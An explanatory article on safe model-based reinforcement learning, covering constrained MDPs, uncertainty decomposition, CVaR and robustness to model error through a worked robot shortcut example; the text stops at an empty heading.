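# Safe model-based reinforcement learning when the environment's dynamics are uncertain

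## Learned dynamics, safety constraints and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent might control a robot arm, a simulated car or a character in a video game. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its environment will do next, and uses these predictions to compare courses of action before trying them. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and after deployment.

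An agent that plans with a learned model can do harm for two reasons. The environment may be random, so a sensible decision sometimes turns out badly. Or the model may be wrong, so the agent makes a bad decision without its calculations showing the problem. Researchers designed a family of risk-averse methods to deal with randomness, but much of the difficulty in the field comes from model errors.

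### States, actions and a budget for cost

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process. At time t the environment is in a state sₜ, for example the position and speed of a robot. The agent takes an action aₜ, receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and the environment moves to a new state. The transition dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ from the current state and action; earlier history makes no difference. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, usually with a discount factor γ, below 1, that shrinks the later ones:

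Z = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E(Z).

A constrained Markov decision process keeps a second running total. Every step also carries a cost c(s, a), say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a budget d for the expected sum of these costs, C(π):

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) = E( Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ≤ d

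A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Many algorithms solve it by giving cost a weight λ. The agent maximises r − λc as if it had no constraint, and the algorithm raises λ when C(π) exceeds d and lowers it when C(π) is below d.

The budget limits the average cost. If each collision costs 1, there is no discounting and d = 0.01, a policy that collides once in every hundred episodes meets the constraint. This is too weak for some machines. Kushwaha and colleagues mention robots' torque limits, which must hold at every step because exceeding them once can cause irreversible damage. More important here, C(π) is an expectation under the true dynamics P. An agent that does not know P must estimate C(π), and if it uses a learned model to do so, it satisfies the budget under that model, but not necessarily under P.

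### The model-based loop

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, give a clear version of how such an agent learns. Their algorithm, PETS, goes through these steps:

1. Collect data. The agent acts at random for one trial and stores every transition (s, a, s′).
2. Fit a model that predicts s′ from s and a.
3. Plan. From the current state, the planner draws many candidate sequences of actions, simulates each one in the model and adds up the predicted reward. It then draws new candidates close to the ones that scored best, and repeats.
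4. Act. The agent executes only the first action of the best sequence, stores what happened, and plans again from wherever it has ended up.
5. Refit the model on the enlarged data at the end of the trial, and go back to step 3.

Planning a sequence of actions, executing the first and then replanning is called model predictive control. The main attraction of planning with a learned model this way is that it needs less data. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two well-known algorithms that learn without a model.

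The agent can also use the model to train a policy on long stretches of simulated experience, then run that policy instead of the planner in step 3. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that such a policy can still carry the model's biases even if it never queries the model after deployment.

Step 1 already poses a safety problem, because random actions on a real machine are chosen without regard to any constraint. Safe exploration is the stricter requirement that the agent satisfy the constraint while it learns as well as afterwards.

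### Why optimisation finds the model's errors

Suppose an agent compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's score for each plan has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent picks the plan with the highest score, which overestimates that plan's value by about 2.5 on average. The average overestimate grows as the agent searches more plans with the same model, reaching about 3.2 for 1,000 plans.

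This is called model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and collecting artificially high returns from them that do not carry over to the true environment. Fitting the model well on average is only a partial defence. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) observes that training minimises prediction error, whereas the agent's objective is reward, and improving one does not necessarily improve the other. A model can be accurate over the transitions in its data and badly wrong in the few states to which an optimised plan leads.

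The training loop corrects some of these errors. If the model is too optimistic about a manoeuvre, the agent tries it and the outcome goes into the data. This is a poor way to correct errors when safety matters, because the outcome may be an accident. If the model is too pessimistic, the error tends to persist, since the agent has no reason to try the manoeuvre.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how general this problem is. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another under the model but a lower return under the true dynamics. The paper proves that if the agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, every imperfect model is exploitable unless policies rank in the same order under the model and the true dynamics, or all policies are equally good under one of the two. Considering only nearly optimal policies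 does not avoid this result. However, the proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and the definition counts a reversed ranking even when the difference in return is trivial.

The paper bounds the size of the reversal. Let δ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the model's probability for any event at the next step and the true probability. With rewards between 0 and 1, if one policy's expected return exceeds another's by more than δ/(1 − γ)² in the model, its true expected return cannot be lower than the other's by more than that amount. The effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.001, the bound at a horizon of 10 steps is 0.1, or 1% of the maximum possible return of 10. At a horizon of 100 steps it is 10, or 10% of the maximum of 100. Actual reversals may be much smaller.

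*Dream-MPC* (2026) found small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to a short prediction horizon, probably helped by replanning at every step. That explanation fits the bound, but the paper also notes that models for other environments may be less accurate.

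### Three kinds of model

To avoid exploiting a model's errors, an agent needs to estimate where the model may be wrong and distinguish this from randomness in the environment. That randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it includes effects such as gusts of wind or a wheel that slips on some runs and grips on others. More data improves estimates of it but does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true dynamics, which informative data reduces. Commonly used models differ in how they represent the two.

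**Gaussian processes.** A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs correlate. Conditioning on the data gives a mean prediction and a variance at every new input. For example, with a prior variance of 1 and one noise-free observation, the variance at a new input is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the function's values at the new and observed inputs. The variance is 0 at the data point, 0.19 where ρ = 0.9, and 1 far away. This variance is epistemic, and a separate noise term, normally the same everywhere, represents the aleatoric part. Gaussian processes do very well with little data. In experiments by Chua and colleagues, one slightly beat PETS at balancing a pole on a cart. However, the computation required grows with the cube of the number of time steps, and they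 could not run it on their three larger tasks. Common kernels also assume smooth dynamics, which is a poor assumption for a robot whose foot hits the floor.

**Ensembles of probabilistic networks.** A probabilistic neural network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state. For a state with one dimension, training minimises the sum, over the recorded transitions, of

(s′ − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

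The first term penalises errors, less so where σ² is large, and the second stops the network from making σ² large everywhere. The best σ² for a given input is the typical squared error there, so the network learns to represent aleatoric uncertainty. Chua and colleagues warn, though, that σ² can take arbitrary values far from the data. PETS trains five such networks, each on its own random resample of the data, drawn with replacement. The five should agree where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce. Their disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, though how well it tracks real error has to be measured. In the comparison by Chua and colleagues, ensembles of probabilistic networks performed best on every task except pole balancing, and single networks without a variance output came last.

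**Latent world models.** When the agent sees camera images, predicting every pixel is wasteful. A latent world model compresses what the agent has seen into a short internal code and predicts the next code. ("World model" has looser uses too. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, contrast the narrow sense, a learned transition function with a reward predictor, with that of a general-purpose simulator.) The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents, built on a recurrent state-space model. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the paper on the second Dreamer, writes its core in three lines, where x is the image:

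hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The first line updates a deterministic memory h from the previous step. The second samples a random code z using the current image. The third predicts the code from the memory alone, and training moves this prediction towards the code from the second line. Other networks predict the reward from h and z. Once trained, the model can run forward without images, using only the first and third lines. DreamerV3, the third version, trains its policy entirely on such imagined trajectories, as *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes.

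Sampling ẑ at random lets the model represent randomness in the environment. But the model has a single set of weights, so it doesn't represent uncertainty about the dynamics unless the designer adds something like an ensemble. Wang and colleagues also point out that compression may remove a hazard from the code, and that it is hard to audit the code for what has been lost.

### Splitting the variance

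Let y be the robot's next position and let θ index the candidate models. Model θ predicts y with mean μ(θ) and variance σ²(θ). A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, so under model θ the mean of y² is σ²(θ) + μ(θ)². Averaging over the models, each weighted by its plausibility given the data, gives

E(y²) = E(σ²(θ)) + E(μ(θ)²)

Now subtract the square of the overall mean, (E μ(θ))². The last two terms together are the variance of μ(θ), and the result is the law of total variance:

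Var(y) = E(σ²(θ)) + Var(μ(θ))

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) identifies the first term, the average of the models' variances, as the aleatoric part and the second term, the variance of their means, as the epistemic part.

Suppose an ensemble has two equally weighted members that predict the next position with means 0 and 4, each with variance 1. The aleatoric variance is the average of the members' variances, which is 1. The epistemic variance is the variance of their means. The overall mean is 2, so the epistemic variance is ((0 − 2)² + (4 − 2)²)/2 = 4. The total variance is 1 + 4 = 5.

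A second ensemble, whose members both predict mean 2 and variance 5, has the same total variance of 5, but all of it is aleatoric. For the first ensemble, a few observations at this point would show which member is closer to the truth, and the total variance would fall towards 1. For the second, more data will not reduce the variance if the members are right. The two cases also call for different kinds of caution, because averaging the first ensemble's predictions suggests a robot at position 2, two standard deviations away from what either member expects.

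An experiment by Depeweg and colleagues shows that epistemic uncertainty depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn, as well as on how much data is available. They trained a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights, on 7,500 random transitions from "wet-chicken", a small simulated system with abrupt, noisy dynamics. Data were scarcest in one corner of the state space, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in another, next to an edge where the agent is sent back to the start, because the dynamics there are harder to learn. The group then used the network's uncertainty to select more training data. The network predicted held-out transitions better when they selected data by epistemic uncertainty (average log-likelihood 1.18) than by total uncertainty (0.57).

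Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty behave differently over several steps, because the noise is new at each step while the true dynamics, though unknown, stay the same. One variant of PETS reflects this by using a single ensemble member throughout each simulated trajectory. For any future state, the aleatoric part of the variance is then the variance across one member's trajectories, averaged over the members, and the epistemic part is the variance between the members' means.

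The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty reflects only the models being averaged. If both models predict a mean of 0 and the true mean is 4, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is still zero.

### The return distribution and CVaR

The same two sources of uncertainty reach the return. Fix a policy and one set of dynamics, and Z is still a random quantity, because the environment and possibly the policy are random. Its probability distribution is the return distribution, and distributional reinforcement learning learns the whole of it where ordinary methods learn only the mean. The learning rests on a recursion. The return from state s has the same distribution as the immediate reward plus γ times the return from the next state:

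Z(s) ~ r(s, a) + γ Z(s′), with a drawn from π and s′ from P

A network often stores the distribution as a list of quantiles, the values below which 10%, 20%, 30% and so on of the returns fall.

*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the distribution of a policy's returns under the true dynamics from a similar-looking distribution of its expected returns. The second comes from repeatedly drawing candidate dynamics according to their plausibility and computing the policy's expected return under each draw. Its spread is epistemic and vanishes as data accumulate, while the spread of returns under the true dynamics does not.

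A risk-averse agent looks at the bad end of the return distribution. Its most common yardstick is the conditional value at risk, CVaR. At level τ it is the average return in the worst fraction τ of cases. If F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of the return, then

CVaR at level τ = (1/τ) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 0 to τ

Suppose ten returns are equally likely: −20, 0, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10 and 15. Their mean is 5. The worst 20% of cases are the first two, so CVaR at level 0.2 is their mean, (−20 + 0)/2 = −10. At level τ = 1, CVaR equals the mean of all ten returns, and as τ shrinks it approaches the worst case. The calculation assumes the return distribution is known, but an agent with a learned model has only that model's estimate of it.

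### A detour and a shortcut

We can compare methods on a small decision problem. A robot has to reach a goal and can choose between two routes. The detour always gives a return of 6. The shortcut gives 10 if the robot does not crash and −100 if it does. The robot has tried the shortcut 20 times without a crash. Each attempt has an independent 10% chance of a crash, but the robot does not know this.

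Researchers have run experiments on close relatives of this problem. In a grid world built by Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a path along a cliff has an expected return of 4.8, with a 5% wind that can blow the agent off the ledge, and a safe path returns exactly 4. There the risky path is better on average, and avoiding it is a matter of taste for risk. The shortcut is different. With crash probability p its expected return is

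10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

which at p = 0.1 is −1. Even an agent with no aversion to risk should take the detour, if it knows p. The shortcut is worth taking on average only when p is below 4/110, or about 3.6%.

Twenty clean runs do not settle on which side of that line p lies:

| Crash probability p | Expected return of the shortcut | Chance of 20 runs without a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 100% |
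| 1% | 8.9 | 82% |
| 3.6% | 6 | 48% |
| 10% | −1 | 12% |

With the true probability, a robot would see a record this clean about one time in eight. The estimate that makes this record most likely is still p = 0, the observed frequency. A single fitted model treated as the truth is called a nominal model, and in this one the shortcut's return distribution puts all its probability on 10. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is d = 0.01, the shortcut's true expected cost is 0.1, ten times the budget, but its expected cost in the nominal model is 0, so it appears to satisfy the constraint.

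Uncertainty about whether a particular run ends in a crash is aleatoric, and it would remain even if p were known exactly. Uncertainty about the value of p is epistemic, so more runs would reduce it, but each run has a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

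## What mathematics says risk-averse distributional methods cover

The robot in the shortcut problem has completed 20 runs without a crash, and its fitted crash rate is 0. Making it risk-averse does not keep it off the shortcut. This follows from the equation that distributional methods use to learn returns and from the definition of CVaR. The same formulas show that these methods do protect against many model errors, as long as the model gives the dangerous outcome a nonzero probability.

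### One transition rule

For a pair of state and action, the recursion for the return distribution takes this form, known as the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) ~ r(s, a) + γ Z(s′, a′), with s′ drawn from P(· | s, a) and a′ from π(· | s′)

Substituting the equation for Z into itself gives r(s, a) + γ r(s′, a′) + γ² Z(s″, a″), and each further substitution adds one more state drawn from P. Apart from random choices by the policy and noise in the rewards, all the randomness in Z comes from sampling states from P. A different P would give a different Z, but the equation has no term for uncertainty about which P is true.

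A learning agent does not have P, so it uses data instead. *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Zhang and Chen, 2020) represents the return from each state and action by 51 samples. For every stored transition, the algorithm generates 51 sample returns from the next state, multiplies them by γ and adds the reward. It then trains a network to produce matching samples for the original state and action. A second network, the policy, shifts towards actions with a higher CVaR. The frequencies of the stored next states replace P in this algorithm, as the model's predictions do when an agent trains inside a learned model.

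On the shortcut, all 20 stored runs ended with a return of 10, so all 51 samples converge to 10. A larger network or more samples would give the same result.

### CVaR as a worst case

Suppose the possible returns z₁, z₂, … have probabilities p₁, p₂, … under the model. CVaR at level τ is the solution of

minimise w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ pᵢ/τ and w₁ + w₂ + … = 1

The weights w are a new set of probabilities. An adversary who wants the lowest possible mean return, and may multiply any probability by up to 1/τ, gives the worst return as much weight as the limit allows, then the second worst, and so on until the weights add up to 1. Because these probabilities are multiplied by 1/τ, the weights add up to 1 once they cover the worst fraction τ of cases, and the mean return over those cases is the CVaR.

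In the earlier example of ten equally likely returns, τ = 0.2 limits each weight to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The adversary puts 0.5 on −20 and 0.5 on 0, and the result is −10, as before.

This dual form, as mathematicians call it, shows exactly which errors CVaR covers. If the model gives an event probability q, the worst case gives it at most

min(1, q/τ)

On the shortcut, a crash is the worst outcome, so the adversary uses the whole allowance and the CVaR is 10 − 110 × min(1, q/τ). The detour always returns 6. At τ = 0.05 the agent chooses as follows:

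| Crash probability in the model | Worst-case crash probability | CVaR of the shortcut | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | shortcut |
| 0.1% | 2% | 7.8 | shortcut |
| 0.18% | 3.6% | 6 | either |
| 0.5% | 10% | −1 | detour |
| 5% or more | 100% | −100 | detour |

The worst-case crash probability reaches the true value of 10% only if the model's estimate is at least 0.5%. The agent still chooses correctly at some lower estimates, because the detour is better once the worst-case probability exceeds 3.6%. It takes the detour even when the model estimates 0.2%, a fiftyfold understatement. An agent that maximises expected return chooses correctly only if the model understates the probability less than threefold.

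However, this margin multiplies the fitted probabilities, so it leaves a probability of zero unchanged. With a fitted crash rate of 0, the shortcut has a CVaR of 10 at every level τ, so lowering τ, the usual way to make such an agent more cautious, has no effect. Many learned models never output a probability of exactly zero, but they can output one so small that multiplying it makes little practical difference. A Gaussian prediction gives a probability of about one in a billion to an outcome more than six standard deviations below its mean, and a factor of 20 raises that to two in a hundred million.

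Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, produced this failure in a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three hazard cells, and about 27% of drives along it end in a crash, but its expected reward is still higher than that of a safe detour. The agent plans from a fixed dataset that contains only a few observations of the hazard cells. When none of those observations was a crash, an agent that minimised risk under the fitted crash rates drove into the hazard. The same CVaR rule never led to a crash when it was applied to a set of plausible crash rates, so the failure came from the fitted rates rather than from CVaR.

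### Risk aversion as robustness to bounded error

There is a serious argument that risk aversion deals with model error as well as randomness. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, give it a precise form. They consider an adversary who changes the transition probabilities during an episode, multiplying the one at step t by a factor δₜ. The changed probabilities must still add up to 1, and along every possible trajectory the factors must satisfy

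δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η

The CVaR of the total cost at level τ provably equals the worst expected cost that an adversary can cause by multiplying transition probabilities along a trajectory, if the product of its factors cannot exceed a budget η = 1/τ. At τ = 0.05, the budget is 20, so the adversary can multiply one transition's probability by 20 or two transitions' probabilities by about 4.5 each, but it cannot multiply both by 20. An agent that optimises CVaR therefore protects itself against all the wrong models this budget allows, without having to list them.

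In the theorem, each factor depends only on the current and previous states, but the proof reweights whole trajectories freely, which in general requires factors that depend on the entire episode so far. If the factors depend only on the two states, the worst expected cost may be lower than the CVaR but never higher, so the protection still holds.

The budget covers only smaller errors when they recur, because their factors multiply along a trajectory. Suppose a hazard is twice as likely as the model predicts and a robot meets it five times in an episode. The trajectory on which the hazard strikes every time needs a factor of 2⁵ = 32, so a budget that covers a twentyfold error at one step does not fully cover a twofold error at five. The shortfall in protection is small if such trajectories are rare.

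A second argument for the same view goes through the standard deviation. Let p₀ be the model's probability for each trajectory and p the true one, and suppose that the two differ by no more than ε in χ²-divergence:

Σ (p − p₀)²/p₀ ≤ ε

Let the return z have mean μ and standard deviation σ under the model. Because p and p₀ both sum to 1, the true mean differs from μ by Σ (z − μ)(p − p₀). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of this sum to σ√ε, so the true expected return is at least

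μ − σ√ε

For small ε there is a distribution that attains this value. Clavier, Allassonnière and Le Pennec (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation*, build their method on this result. Their agent estimates σ from the quantiles of its return distribution and maximises the mean minus a constant times σ. (Their formula has ε where their own derivation gives √ε. This hardly matters in practice, because they tune the constant by experiment.)

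The χ²-divergence is one of the φ-divergences, which measure the distance between two distributions through the ratios p/p₀. Clavier and colleagues define these divergences so that p must be 0 wherever p₀ is 0. This leaves the same gap in the shortcut example. If the model's crash rate is 0.1%, a radius of ε = 9.8 is just enough to include the true rate of 10%. If the model's rate is 0.01%, the radius must be about 100, and if it is 0, no radius is enough. When the model's rate is 0, the standard deviation of the return is also 0, so the penalty disappears whatever the constant.

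Experiments support the robustness claim for moderate errors. Chow and colleagues planned routes on a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, where 5% of moves went to a random neighbouring cell. They computed a risk-neutral policy and a risk-averse policy (CVaR level 0.11) on one map, then shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability one half. In 400 runs over 20 altered maps, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the risk-averse policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the risk-averse policy's average cost was only 4% higher.

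The theorem alone does not explain this result, because the model assigns probability 0 to a collision in a cell that the map shows as free, even if an obstacle has moved there. A more likely explanation is that caution about the known 5% noise kept the agent at a distance from obstacles, which moved by only one cell. Risk aversion can protect against an error outside its formal guarantee when precautions against a known danger also happen to work against an unknown one. It does not provide this protection on the shortcut, where the model shows no danger to avoid.

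Two other sets of tests used simulated walking robots. Singh and colleagues added random noise to the forces that a robot's policy applied. On BipedalWalker, the risk-averse policies beat the risk-neutral one at every noise level. On two other robots, the best policies were trained on the worst 90% and the worst half of returns, so the right degree of caution varied. Clavier and colleagues trained robots at their normal mass and tested them at between half and twice that mass. Penalties of about 5 for one robot and 2 for another made performance more robust, but too strong a penalty lowered the average return on a third. However, they identified these values from tests on the altered robots, which a designer cannot run without knowing how the real machine will differ from the model.

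### The whole return or each step

Chow and colleagues' theorem concerns static CVaR, the CVaR of the whole return. Some methods instead use nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step. The value of a state and action is then the immediate reward plus the discounted CVaR of the next state's value.

Static and nested CVaR can differ greatly. Suppose a robot passes ten gates and has an independent 5% chance of scraping each one, with a reward of −1 per scrape. In the worst 5% of episodes it scrapes 2.25 gates on average, so the static CVaR at τ = 0.05 is −2.25. Nested CVaR is calculated as if the robot scraped every gate, which gives −10, although the probability of ten scrapes is about one in ten trillion.

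Static CVaR lets the adversary raise probabilities by a total factor of up to 20 over the whole episode, while nested CVaR allows a factor of up to 20 at each step. Nested CVaR therefore covers the hazard whose probability the model halves every time, an error that can compound to exceed the static limit. However, it also produces the extreme caution seen in the gate example. Under either version, the adversary cannot raise a probability that the model sets to zero.

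Static CVaR is harder to optimise because the best action can depend on the rewards so far. A robot that has already lost a lot may have reason to act differently from one in the same place that has lost nothing. The standard remedy starts from another formula for CVaR, where η now stands for a target return:

CVaR at level τ = the maximum over η of η − E(max(η − Z, 0))/τ

For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall. If the state includes the amount still required to reach the target, the agent has all the information it needs to do this. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, credit this construction to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). They note a practical weakness in that the learning signal arrives only at the end of the episode. Their own version spreads the signal over the steps without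 changing the optimal policy.

Many distributional agents lack this extra variable. Lim and Malik, cited by Muni and colleagues, showed that common distributional methods for risk-sensitive control learn policies that are optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. Such an agent may still behave cautiously, but the equivalence with bounded model error doesn't guarantee any particular level of caution.

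Chow and colleagues used a different extra variable, the current risk level τ, which their algorithm updates during the episode. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that this method can return a suboptimal policy, however finely it divides the range of risk levels. Several later algorithms have the same flaw.

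For example, a robot starts in room A or room B with equal chance. Room B always gives 6. In room A the robot can take a certain 4 or a coin flip between 0 and 10. At τ = 0.5, taking the certain 4 gives a CVaR of 4, which is the best achievable. The coin flip gives 3, because the worst half of cases then consists of the zeros and half of the sixes.

The algorithm returns about 4.33. It has the adversary weight the rooms first, then selects the best action in room A for that weight. The adversary's best choice is then a weight of 5/6 on room A, which gives (5/6) × 4 + (1/6) × 6 ≈ 4.33. No real policy reaches this value, because the robot has to choose its behaviour in room A before the adversary reweights the rooms.

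*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the problem to this difference between the value the algorithm assigns to a policy and the policy's actual CVaR. In this example the assigned value is too optimistic, which matters for safety because the policy looks safer than it is. The flaw does not affect the theorem about perturbed transitions, which holds for any fixed policy. It also does not invalidate the grid experiment, which counted the failures of the policy the algorithm actually produced.

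### Two situations with one return distribution

Even an exact return distribution does not separate randomness in each run from uncertainty about the environment, and the difference matters for safety. In one version of the shortcut, long experience has shown that each run has an independent 5% chance of a crash. In another, there is a 5% probability that the route has a defect that makes every run crash, and otherwise it is perfectly safe.

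| | Known 5% crash rate | 5% belief that every run crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next run | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 |
| CVaR of the next run at τ = 0.05 | −100 | −100 |
| Crashes in 100 runs | about 5 (standard deviation 2.2) | 0 or 100 |
| Crash probability after one clean run | 5% | 0 |

An agent that considers only the return distribution of a single episode treats the two cases alike. For a company with 100 robots, the first case means a steady repair bill, while the second means a small chance of losing the whole fleet. A single test run with an expendable robot would reveal whether the fleet is at risk in the second case, but would show almost nothing in the first.

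*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes a robust objective with the opposite limitation. The objective is to find the policy with the best expected return under the worst dynamics in a set. This protects against uncertainty about the dynamics but does not account for variation between runs, so it suits a policy that runs often enough for good and bad luck to average out.

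Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a fair coin to illustrate how beliefs about an average differ from the distribution of outcomes. After many tosses, the beliefs narrow to a point near 0.5, while the outcomes stay split between heads and tails.

Their Lemma 5 quantifies the loss from confusing the two. One action pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the other always pays 1 − ε, where ε is less than one half. The agent knows these payoffs and their probabilities. It chooses by Thompson sampling, an exploration method that draws a plausible value for each action from the agent's beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. Used correctly, the method always picks the second action, because the agent is certain that the first is worth 0.5 on average, which is less than 1 − ε.

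Now suppose the agent draws from the return distributions instead. Half the time it draws a 1 for the first action, which beats 1 − ε, and so it takes the worse action. Each such choice costs 1/2 − ε on average. Over T steps the expected loss is at least

½ (½ − ε) T

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.2 per step for as long as the agent runs, and more data won't reduce it because the agent has nothing left to learn.

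The lemma is about exploration, but confusing the spread of returns with uncertainty about the dynamics is also dangerous in a safety monitor. A monitor that stopped the robot whenever its predicted returns were widely spread would interrupt the agent in the lemma, which has no doubts about the dynamics. It would let the agent on the shortcut crash, because that agent's predicted returns have no spread even though it knows very little. Osband and colleagues add that using uncertainty about the mean to judge the spread of outcomes can do equal damage when an agent cares about risk.

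### What remains uncovered

Risk-averse distributional methods cover randomness that the model represents and limited errors in the probabilities of outcomes that the model already contains. They cover six forms of uncertainty about dynamics only partly or not at all.

The first is scarce data. The designer chooses τ, so the adversary's limit of 1/τ does not change with the amount of data. Twenty crash-free runs on the shortcut produce the same return distribution as 20,000, but at the 95% confidence level, 20 runs are compatible with crash rates up to 14%, and 20,000 only with rates up to 0.015%. Even when the data include bad outcomes, few runs fall in the tail. With 20 runs, an estimate of CVaR at τ = 0.05 depends only on the worst run.

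In the extreme case, an event never appears in the data, so its fitted frequency is 0 and no reweighting can raise it. Training several models on resampled data does not necessarily help either. Osband and colleagues point out that if an agent has only ever observed a reward of zero, no amount of resampling will lead it to simulate a positive one. Similarly, resampling 20 crash-free runs produces only crash-free runs. Information about crashes has to come from somewhere else, such as a prior belief or a deliberately wide set of models.

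An agent that averages over its uncertainty about the dynamics can still underestimate risk when its errors persist over time. Suppose a robot crosses 100 similar patches of floor, and its slip probability is either 0 on all of them or 20% on all of them, with the two cases equally plausible. The posterior predictive model, which averages the candidates by their probability given the data, gives 10% on each patch. A planner that draws from this average afresh at every step predicts 20 or more slips in only 0.2% of episodes. The correct figure is 27%, because the slip probability is the same on every patch. This is more than 100 times the predicted figure, well beyond the factor of 20 that τ = 0.05 allows.

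Hidden state leads to the same arithmetic. Suppose that half of all floors are polished, that robots slip on 20% of the patches on polished floors and never on others, and that the robot's sensors cannot tell the two kinds of floor apart. A one-step model learns a slip rate of 10%, which is right on average, and more data from the same sensors will not change it. But if the agent builds its return distribution step by step from this model, it will greatly underestimate the probability of long runs of slips. The Bellman equation assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next one, and here the state omits whether the floor is polished.

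Under misspecification, none of the candidate models is the true one. For example, if a foot either grips or slides, a model with Gaussian predictions may predict something in between, with some spread. As data accumulate, the fit converges to the best available Gaussian, and CVaR reweights that Gaussian's outcomes. Whether the result is cautious enough depends on how much probability that Gaussian assigns to sliding.

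Finally, the dynamics can change after training, for example when tyres wear, loads shift or people move furniture. The return distribution describes the conditions under which the agent collected its data, and more data from those conditions only makes the outdated description more precise. The tests with altered masses and noisy motors show that risk aversion can compensate for some changes of this kind. However, the margin it provides depends on τ and the old probabilities, so it does not grow as the dynamics move further from those the agent trained on.

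## Ways to put uncertainty about the model into the decision

A risk-averse agent fails on the shortcut because it plans with a single fitted model, in which a crash has probability 0. To fix this, the agent can plan with many candidate models, including some in which the robot can crash. It can average the candidates, apply separate degrees of caution to outcomes and to models, apply caution only to models, prepare for the worst model in a set, or plan for how its beliefs will change as it acts.

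### What 20 clean runs imply

Most of these methods need a probability for each candidate model. Bayes' rule supplies it by multiplying a prior, the probability before seeing the data, by the probability of the data under that model, and rescaling so that the results sum to 1. For a crash probability p, a convenient prior is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), with density proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

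and mean a/(a + b). Twenty runs without a crash multiply this density by (1 − p)²⁰. The result, called the posterior, is Beta(a, b + 20), and the probability that the next run ends in a crash is its mean, a/(a + b + 20). In effect the prior counts as a crashes and b clean runs that the robot has already made. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the Beta, as Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, explain.

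A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives a crash probability of 1/22, or 4.5%. The shortcut's mean return is then 10 − 110/22 = 5, so even a risk-neutral agent takes the detour, which returns 6. The shortcut's CVaR at τ = 0.05 is −90.

But a designer who knows that such routes are usually safe might choose Beta(0.1, 9.9), which has a mean of 1% and the weight of ten runs. The posterior crash probability is 0.1/30 = 1/300, the mean return is 9.6 and the CVaR is 2.7. A risk-neutral agent takes the shortcut and a risk-averse one takes the detour. If the prior has the same weight but a mean of 0.5%, the crash probability falls to 1/600, the CVaR rises to 6.3, and the risk-averse agent takes the shortcut too.

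The true crash probability is 10%, so all three posterior means are too low. With only 20 runs, the choice of route depends on the prior, and there is too little data to tell which prior was reasonable. Records from similar robots might help in choosing one. Zhou and colleagues mention learning a prior through Bayesian meta-learning, but they are discussing mixture models, whose priors they consider hard to choose when observations are few.

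### Averaging the models

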